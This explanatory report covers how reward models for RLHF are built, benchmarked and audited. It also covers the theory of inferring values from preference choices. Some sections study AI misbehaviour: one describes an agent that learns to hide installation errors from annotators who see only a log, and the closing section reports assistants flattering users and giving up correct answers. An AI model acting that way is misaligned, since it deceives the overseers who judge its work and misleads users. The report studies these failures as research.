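| Reward model | Agreement with Arena visitors | Arena score of the trained agent |
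|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |

The agent scored 1178 before this training, so the best reward model improved it enough to win about 55% of votes against the original version. Four of the nine reward models did not improve the agent. One of these, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scores 93.8% on RewardBench, and Frick and colleagues found that top models' RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the quality of the resulting agents. Accuracy on the visitors' earlier choices was the best predictor of agent quality, with a correlation of 0.77.

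That figure should be treated with caution because it comes from only nine reward models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also chose the best of many measures after seeing the results. The same public supplied the benchmark and judged the agents, so the benchmark predicts only popularity on Arena. More surprisingly, a reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the agent's score better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent in training can exploit a weakness in any one area.

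Malik and colleagues found that the value of a benchmark depends on how developers use the reward model. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers from a fixed agent, and RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. They then used 17 of the reward models to train agents with PPO. Reward models with low scores produced poor agents, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models produced poor agents because they had started from a different language model than the agent or been trained on different prompts. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe of a top-scoring reward model and apply it to their own agent.

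### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores answers in the right order, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers an agent is likely to write, the agent improves slowly, even if the model ranks them all correctly.

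A less accurate reward model can improve an agent faster at first. Suppose an agent is equally likely to give a bad, a fair or a good answer, with true values of 0, 1 and 2. One reward model scores them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, which gets all three comparisons right. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1.8, so it wrongly puts the fair answer above the good one and is only 67% accurate. Each training step raises or lowers the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its score is from the average. The first model therefore hardly changes the agent, while the second immediately steers it away from the bad answer. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the true reward starts to rise 90 times as fast with the second model. If training went on long enough, though, that model would lead the agent to settle on the fair answer.

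Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the first model, but not a model whose scores are close together on some prompts and far apart on others. The spread also depends on the agent, since a reward model may clearly separate one agent's typical answers but barely separate another's. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every agent.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared three reward models and found that the one with the highest score on RM-Bench produced the weakest agent on Arena Hard. In RM-Bench, the rejected answer may differ from the correct one by a single wrong word. Their reward model trained on the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on this benchmark, their English one 79.9%, and an older model 70.7%. The agents trained with these models scored 69.8, 87.0 and 80.7 points respectively on Arena Hard, up from 62.4 before the training.

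Low variance is only one possible cause. Each agent also trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, and an AI model judged the results. The multilingual reward model was much less biased towards long answers, too. When the wrong answer was the longer one, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. If the AI judge was biased towards long answers, it would have favoured the agent trained with the English model.

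### How developers train reward models in 2026

Many of the comparisons now come from AI models. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. In 2023, two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 for all their annotations. AI feedback is cheap, but a reward model trained on it picks up the annotator's errors and preferences, and GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers.

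Newer methods use people to guide the AI annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combined careful human labels with labels from human-guided AI judges to assemble 40 million comparisons, and kept 26 million after curation. Of its eight reward models, the one with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than the best earlier model with 70 billion. The version with 8 billion led RewardBench 2 with 84.1%.

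Other developers use far fewer. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models at NVIDIA with a reward model that reportedly learned from about 82,000 pairs. Their reinforcement learning starts with human preferences, and later stages train mathematics and coding with rewards that a program can check. The first stage also helps with those skills because it makes answers less wordy, which the researchers found improved reasoning.

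Reward models can also reason before they judge. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or not. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both answers against them and picks a winner. During reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only if it picks the right winner and its reasons match a reference list. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. However, Wang, Zeng and colleagues estimate that such a model needs more than a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary reward model for each judgement, which makes it impractical for much of RLHF.

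These methods make it less clear what it means for a reward model to agree with people. Chen and colleagues had a large AI model write an evaluation of each of about 109,000 comparisons, and kept only those where its verdict matched the original label. They describe the labels as human, but one of their main sources, an earlier Skywork collection, mixes human and AI labels. The filter also removes cases where a person and the AI model disagreed, whether or not the person was mistaken. A similar filter did the same with forum votes for WorldPM.

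Benchmarks do not always test reward models against human choices. In RewardBench 2, two AI judges decide which answers are factually accurate, and a program checks whether an answer follows precise instructions. These are sensible ways to measure correctness, but a model can do well on them without predicting what people prefer. The reward models and AI judges listed in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* score between 57% and 68% on the choices of Arena visitors, although some of them exceed 90% on RewardBench. A panel of AI judges assembled by Frick and colleagues reached 69%.

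These very different methods all score just under 70%, as one would expect if they were close to the highest achievable score. They could also be making the same mistakes, since many of them learned from similar data. The Arena votes can't show which explanation is right, because each visitor judged answers to their own question and nobody else judged the same pair.

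## Theory: whether choices between answers reveal values

A reward model could predict people's choices as well as any model can and still fail to capture what they value. People differ from each other in ways the data don't record, and they often judge answers they can't check. They also make mistakes by their own standards, and a choice doesn't include the reason for it. Collecting more comparisons would not solve any of these problems, though some have partial remedies.

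### When people differ for reasons the data omit

A reward model usually learns which answer won, but not who chose it or in what circumstances. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. They prove that when context is hidden, a reward model trained under the usual Bradley–Terry assumption ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, so real reward models follow the rule only roughly.

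Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and 20% from low-income families, and that three possible answers benefit each group as follows.

| Answer | Benefit to a high-income student | Benefit to a low-income student | Average benefit | Borda count |
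|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 90% |
| Campus visits | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Pell Grant | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 20% |

Each student picks whichever answer benefits them more. Everyone prefers essay advice to campus visits, and 80% prefer it to the grant, so essay advice has a Borda count of 90%. Only the low-income students choose the grant, so it comes last even though it has the highest average benefit. An agent trained on these choices would learn to leave the grant out.

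The reason lies in the training loss, which is lowest when each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b).

Both sums run over every answer b, and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The left side grows with r(a), so an answer with more wins must get a higher score. In the example, the scores are about 2.6 for essay advice, 0.7 for campus visits and 0 for the grant.

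A better training method could not recover the average benefit from the same data. If the grant answer were worth only 6 to a low-income student instead of 20, every student would still make the same choices, but the grant's average benefit would be 3.6, the lowest of the three, and ranking it last would be correct. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not how much better it is for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even from unlimited data.

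The two rankings can agree. For example, if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the reward model orders answers by average benefit. Borda count gives less weight to extreme benefits and harms. This hurts the low-income students in this example, but it could be a safeguard where a small group has extreme and dangerous wishes.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose 60 annotators prefer a short answer to a detailed one, 40 prefer the detailed one, and all of them put a rude answer last. The short answer wins with a Borda count of 80%, against 70% for the detailed one. If the 40 falsely rank the rude answer above the short one, the short answer falls to 60% and the detailed one wins. Organized users of a public chatbot might do this, though paid annotators may have little reason to.

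### Predicting a range of opinions, or changing the voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested these on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the hidden context is which of the two instructions a worker was following. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an agent into giving such an answer. Predicting a range and penalizing answers with a wide one reduced this to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

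The penalty worked because a wide range marked answers on which the two instructions conflicted. In the college example it would probably do harm, because students disagree about the grant answer more than about the others, and a penalty on disagreement would push it even lower. Developers can use the predicted range to detect a conflict, but they still have to decide what to do about it. They could give the reward model each student's income so that it could score the answers separately for each group. That would require collecting personal information, and it would not help where everyone has to receive the same answer.

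Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers other rules. One is to choose the option with the largest weighted sum of everyone's benefits. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a decision-maker must use such a sum if it follows every preference that the people it serves all hold, and if it and those people share the same beliefs and satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. The theorem does not determine the weights, although Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. The rule also requires the sizes of the benefits, which comparisons between answers do not supply.

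Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton suggest alternatives in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, such as giving priority to the people whom a decision affects most. In the example, the grant would come first only if each low-income student's choice counted more than eight times as much as a high-income student's. The data don't show whether that is too much weight. A rule that maximizes the benefit to whoever gains least would choose essay advice, which is worth 5 to everyone. Choosing between these rules is a moral decision, and developers make it when they use the standard method, perhaps without noticing.

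### When annotators see only part of the work

People who agree on what they want can also reward the wrong answer because they cannot see what the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an agent that installs software while an annotator reads only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the annotator has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error.

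Suppose half of all installation attempts succeed. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −7 and skipping the installation 0. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. An annotator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so assigns the empty log an expected value of −0.7.

| What the agent does | True average value | Value as it appears to the annotator |
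|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 1.5 | 4.65 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.7 |

RLHF would teach this agent to hide errors unless annotators believed that more than 71% of logs without error messages came from failed runs. Collecting more comparisons would not help, as with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent's behaviour makes annotators overestimate its results, whether or not it intends to. Excessive suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices too much performance to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. When what annotators see depends only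 on what happened, with no randomness, an agent that is optimal for RLHF but not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly optimal agent.

One remedy is to include the annotators' beliefs in the training formula. If developers know that an annotator thinks hidden failures have only a 10% chance of occurring, they can correct for it. The researchers tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and it found the best behaviour in three. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the choices did not contain enough information to guarantee it. For example, an annotator who cannot tell from the log whether the agent suppressed errors before a success cannot reveal a preference between the two possibilities. The method also requires developers to know what each annotator believes, although small mistakes about those beliefs cause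 only small errors when the choices contain enough information.

Better-informed annotators would reduce the problem. NVIDIA let its HelpSteer3 annotators search the web, and developers could have experts examine the full record of an agent's work in a sample of cases. This is expensive, and reviewers may not read a log of several thousand lines even if they have access to it. Annotators could also question the agent about what it did, but Lang and colleagues note that nobody has solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

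### When the same choices fit opposite values

Someone who knows everything relevant about two answers can still choose badly between them. Suppose a person always picks the flattering reply over the critical one. They may value flattery and be choosing well, or they may value candour and give in to vanity. They may even dislike flattery and always choose whatever they like least. The last explanation is absurd, but all three predict the same choices.

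Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Both are unknown, and an observer sees only the behaviour they produce, p(R). Any values fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough, so watching a person for longer cannot reveal what they value.

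Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, which sets a minimum length. The claim that a person values doing exactly what they did comes close to this minimum. A realistic account is longer because it must also distinguish the person's mistakes from their successes, so preferring the simplest explanation favours useless ones.

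It cannot rule out opposite values either. Let −p be the planner that does with any values what p would do with their opposites. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a person with the opposite values and the opposite planner behaves identically. The second description is only slightly longer than the first, since it adds little more than two minus signs. The argument is partly informal and depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The conclusion that observers need some assumption about how people err does not depend on that choice, because it already follows from the fact that any values fit any behaviour.

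RLHF assumes that people's errors are random, because it models their choices with Bradley–Terry. If this were true, and annotators saw everything relevant, unlimited comparisons would determine the hidden scores behind their choices up to a constant. But if annotators are systematically swayed by confident or flattering answers, the reward model learns this bias as if it were a value. The comparisons alone cannot show how much of a score comes from bias.

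People infer each other's values all the time, so this is not a reason to give up on inferring them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that developers could build in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that many errors result from using limited time and attention sensibly, so that a choice made after long thought should count for more than a hasty one. This would help to explain why annotators who have no time to check facts reward fluent mistakes. But it is still an assumption, and it would not correct a bias that persists after long thought.

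*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer from choices that could reflect either a value or a superficial trait. It gave nine models up to 40 examples of a user's choices in which the two always appeared together. For instance, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The test then swapped the traits and asked which option the user would choose. On average, the models picked the option with the user's preferred value only 30% of the time, and every model did worse than chance. Telling them to follow the value raised the figure, but it remained below 50%.

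Both explanations fitted the examples equally well, so the models' choice was not an error. It shows which explanation they tend to favor when the data support both. The result may not carry over to reward models, because these models saw the examples in the prompt and were not trained on them. But preference datasets also contain many accidental correlations between substance and style, and a reward model's scores can come to depend on either or both.

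### Whether a preference can stand for a value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences to represent values at all, even if the preferences are inferred perfectly. A preference only ranks two options, whereas a value such as honesty or health has content that a person uses to choose between them. Two annotators may choose the same answer, one because it admits uncertainty and the other because it is short. Their recorded preferences are identical, but they would disagree about a long answer that admits uncertainty.

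People also can't always rank their options. The researchers give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. This person may prefer neither country, yet not consider them equally good. A reward model has to give each option a number, so it always scores one higher or both the same. An agent trained on these scores may then confidently recommend one option when it should help the person think through the choice.

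Preferences also change. Developers could aim for what people would want if they were better informed, which handles changes that come from learning. But when someone takes up a new way of life, neither their earlier nor their later preferences are mistaken, so this approach doesn't help. The agent may also cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that measuring how well a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish one that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. For example, a chatbot that taught its users to enjoy flattery would score well.

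Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow standards suited to its role. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and leaves hard choices to them. It puts their deeper values ahead of a passing request, and it considers other people's interests. On this view, an agent could be right to give a critical reply to a person who would have chosen a flattering one.

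Their account also provides the best defence of preference data. Annotators usually judge which answer better meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Their choices are therefore imperfect evidence of that standard, and a reward model can learn something useful from them even though a preference is not a value. The researchers accept that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people know how to weigh quality against cost or correctness against length.

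This defence fits a good deal of the earlier evidence. InstructGPT was more truthful in most tests, and people outside its original group of annotators also preferred it. But the defence works only if annotators apply the intended standard and can tell whether an answer meets it. It also depends heavily on how their instructions are worded.

### What annotators think "helpful" means

The instructions given to annotators are often vague. In their survey of feedback learning, Kirk and colleagues argue that the popular goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are unobjectionable only because they are abstract. Papers use "preference" to mean anything from practical usefulness to taste in style to principles of behaviour. Some research teams give annotators long guidelines, while others, including Anthropic's, let annotators interpret the terms themselves. In most of the papers, fewer than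 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and only nine of the 50 papers on large language models documented them well.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, ask developers to decide before collecting data whether they want a general judgement of quality or judgements of named traits, and whether to define those terms themselves or let annotators do it. Disagreement between annotators is an error to reduce if the developers define the terms, but a finding to preserve if the annotators do. In their early work on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues mixed the two approaches on a single page, where they described the judgement as subjective but also considered averaging away disagreement as noise.

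When annotators interpret terms in their own ways, each person's interpretation becomes hidden context, and the reward model combines these interpretations by something like Borda count. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that the reward model also treats all feedback alike, whether a choice expresses a moral commitment or a slight preference for bullet points.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes relying more on prohibitions. People choosing the better of two answers have to weigh accuracy, tone, detail and many other qualities, whose importance depends on the user and the situation. Judging whether an answer breaks a rule is often easier. The results for DeepMind's Sparrow support this, since people agreed more about specific harms than about harm in general. But an agent can obey every prohibition by refusing to help, so developers still need some account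 of what makes an answer good.

### Written principles

Developers can write down the standards they would otherwise leave to annotators. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. The document generally favours judgement over strict rules and does not define good values as a fixed set of correct ones. Anthropic expects a model that understands the reasons to cope better with new situations. According to The Decoder, the company also uses the constitution to create synthetic data for training the model.

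On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well when their instructions do not cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both.

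Written principles can help when choices alone are not enough. A principle that advisers should mention financial aid to students who may need it would protect the Pell Grant answer, even if 80% of users found it dull. Under a principle against flattery, developers should treat the choice of a flattering reply as a mistake, which they could not learn from the choice alone. But a principle against hiding errors does little if the person or model checking the agent's work sees only the log.

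Vagueness remains a problem too, because someone still has to decide what "care" requires in a particular case. With written principles, the model, rather than the annotators, does much of this interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on difficult cases. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate, and prefers clear rules where mistakes would be very serious.

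The companies also decide what the principles say. Amanda Askell of Anthropic defends the idea of "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures" in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), noting, for example, that people dislike manipulation and like respect. Few would disagree, but Kirk and colleagues warn about agreement at this level of abstraction. They recommend drawing on human rights law and existing legal systems, because they consider it dangerous for small groups to make moral judgements that affect all of society. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its standards. Either approach would give the principles more legitimacy, but people would still disagree about how to apply them.

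Models do not automatically follow written principles. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Someone will have to judge the models' answers to find out whether those methods work, and comparisons between answers are one way to collect those judgements.

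## Audits of what preference datasets and reward models contain

Developers who write principles for an agent also need to know whether their comparisons and reward models conflict with those principles. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and measuring a reward model's accuracy does not show why it gives a particular score. Auditors therefore look for features that preferred answers share, and test reward models to see what raises or lowers a score.

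### Turning comparisons into readable features

An auditor who looks only for features chosen in advance, such as length or politeness, will miss any others. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require choosing features in advance. It converts each of the two answers being compared into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The resulting numbers contain information about how the answers differ, but people can't interpret them.

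A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, makes the differences between paired answers readable. In this study it had 32 features for each dataset, and only about four were active for a typical pair, so each feature tended to capture one recognizable contrast, such as whether an answer uses emojis. The researchers gave a language model five pairs in which a feature was strongly active, and it described the difference between the answers. Another model then applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers dropped the feature if the results did not match the feature.

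These steps ignore the annotators' choices and show only what a dataset can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, the choices can't reveal whether people like formality. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment got the same instructions, but the answers they judged were produced differently. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to discuss a subject. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content.

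To find out which features annotators favour, Movva and colleagues fitted this formula for each one:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z measures how much more of the feature A has than B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The researchers estimate α, β and γ from the choices. A positive β means annotators tend to choose answers with the feature. The length term prevents a preference for long answers from counting as a preference for a feature they often have.

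The analysis covered seven datasets and left out questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Together, the features predicted choices with an average ROC-AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. About four short descriptions per pair of responses therefore capture much of what a reward model learns about subjective questions.

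The descriptions also match many of the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 60% of 5,000 such comparisons, an AI judge found that at least one active feature matched the explanation, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

### What annotators favoured

The table shows how some features changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with length held constant.

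| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Anthropic's comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial subject | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
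| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Refusal affected Arena visitors' choices more than any other feature. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer usually correctly refused a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied, while Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to prefer the refusal. Flippant jokes also made an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in Anthropic's data. Developers commonly mix such datasets and may be training on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

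The label for the sustainability result can mislead, because when Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the subject was irrelevant to the questions. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these comparisons might still learn to give lower scores to any response that mentions sustainability, even where it is relevant. Similarly, annotators who dislike unhelpful hedging could teach a model never to express uncertainty.

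On average, the Community Alignment annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning each person's taste in format from up to 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by about one percentage point. The researchers recommend this kind of adjustment because it fits the format of answers to each person without also fitting the answers to their politics.

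### Overruling a thousand votes

Audits can also help correct a dataset. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's comparisons and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it scored 8.9%, far below chance. They then swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, while its performance on the rest of the benchmark hardly changed.

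Part of this improvement may reflect a general preference for refusals. *UNMASK* (2026), an automatic search for superficial cues in datasets, found that apologetic refusals predicted the labels of RewardBench 2's safety answers with perfect precision. A reward model could therefore score higher on safety without learning which requests should be refused. *UNMASK* also found length and formatting cues in other parts of the benchmark.

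The swap also replaced visitors' choices with the ones the researchers thought they should have made. That is easy to defend when the request was for help with a crime, but the researchers' standard did not come from the audit. Applying the same correction to Arena's rankings of language models moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Which model the public likes best therefore depends heavily on whether votes against refusals count.

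Movva and colleagues stress that their features correlate with people's choices but do not necessarily cause them. The choices alone cannot show which feature a person had in mind.

One way to learn why annotators prefer an option is to ask them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had about 450 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas and about 450 others choose between films. After each choice, they showed some participants a plain-language description of what a model would infer from it and let them correct the inferences. The corrections made the model's predictions of other choices more accurate. Ordinary preference datasets rarely include this kind of feedback, so auditors have to guess at reasons that the annotators could have given.

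### Counting values by subject

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) studied which human values appear in the data used for RLHF. They drew up seven categories from the philosophical literature and sorted 6,501 of Anthropic's conversations into them by hand. Information seeking, the pursuit of facts for immediate use, accounted for 37%, and wisdom and knowledge for 31%. Well-being and peace made up 6%, and justice and rights 3%.

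A classifier trained on these labels then sorted three full datasets. People who checked a sample of 500 results judged 84% of them correct. Wisdom and knowledge was the largest category in each dataset, ranging from 34% of Anthropic's conversations to 78% of WebGPT Comparisons, OpenAI's collection of answers to factual questions. Justice and rights made up less than 2% of each dataset.

These figures mostly describe what people talked about. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a conversation in which someone plans to rob a dentist and the assistant objects counts as duty and accountability. In Anthropic's data, the preferred and rejected conversations have almost identical shares: 33.84% and 33.71% for wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% each for justice and rights, so the audit doesn't show which values the annotators favoured. It couldn't show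 this for the other two datasets, because the researchers analysed only one answer to each prompt.

The count is still useful as a measure of coverage, because a reward model can't learn much about rights from a dataset that seldom mentions them. The manual reading also revealed bad labels, such as a preferred answer that complied with a request for ways to make society less beneficial to women.

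### What reward models memorize

A reward model may learn something different from the pattern that an auditor finds in its training data. It can learn general rules, or it can memorize individual comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two by training the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. For each one, they calculated

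counterfactual memorization = P(correct choice when trained on the comparison) − P(correct choice when not).

If the models give the preferred answer a 95% chance after training on a comparison but only 60% otherwise, that comparison's memorization score is 35 percentage points. A score near zero means the models can predict the choice from other examples or can't learn it at all. The researchers held out all of each person's comparisons together, so the models could not predict a person's missing choices from their other ones.

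The researchers used about 58,000 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment. The models could predict most choices they had not seen. To explain the exceptions, the researchers labelled every answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and compliance, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the models' successes and failures.

The best predictor of memorization was how strongly the person had preferred the chosen answer. Performance on training comparisons rose with the strength of the preference, but performance on unseen ones barely changed. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to learn general rules for clear cases and memorize only close calls. The Bradley–Terry loss may explain the result, since a model can lower this loss by widening the gap between two scores even when their order is already right. Widening the gap from 1 to 3, for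 example, cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.05.

The PRISM result may have a simpler cause. The researchers included the strength of each preference in the training formula, so training taught the models which gaps to widen. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where they did not use preference strength in training. Some strong preferences may also be personal, and a model would have trouble predicting those without having seen the person's other choices.

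Reward models also learned to recognize which language model had written an answer. In PRISM, the identity of the language model was the strongest influence on their predictions. The reward models associated the typical style of popular language models with quality, and they usually had to memorize the result when a popular model lost to a less popular one. They did worse when the same model had written both answers, as in RLHF, where one agent writes all the answers.

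In Community Alignment, the models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, but they did not differ from the others in their English or the subjects they discussed, so the models had apparently memorized a side effect of how the researchers collected the data.

On new comparisons, the reward models relied too much on length and compliance. They readily picked long answers that did what the user asked, but had to memorize cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. This suggests why an agent may become wordy in training even if its reward model predicts the original choices well. The agent writes new answers, so the reward model scores them by its general rules, which favor length and compliance, and the exceptions it has memorized help little.

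The study used small reward models with about a billion parameters, though a scaled-down test with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The individual memorization scores are rough because each comparison had only five held-out runs. The features explain 39% of the variation in those scores for PRISM and 33% for Community Alignment. The researchers did not edit answers to test whether any feature caused the results.

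*RewardExplainer* (2026) also checks its explanations against altered answers. In 50 pairs scored by one reward model, it identified six ways an answer might earn undeserved points, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and attaching numbers to uncertainty. Further training on examples aimed at such faults made three reward models less vulnerable to them.

### Whether people reward agreement

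Sycophancy has drawn more attention than any of these faults, especially after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found it in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when users expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged.

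To see whether human choices encourage this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features. They estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, but people also favoured truthful answers. Together, the 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

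The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one of them. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because another reward model had selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096.

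Crowdworkers made similar mistakes. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery can't explain their choices. They had no internet access, and when they preferred a sycophantic answer, it was probably because they could not tell it was false.

Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy, but it reduced them more when the prompt included a request for truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues also attribute part of it to earlier training.

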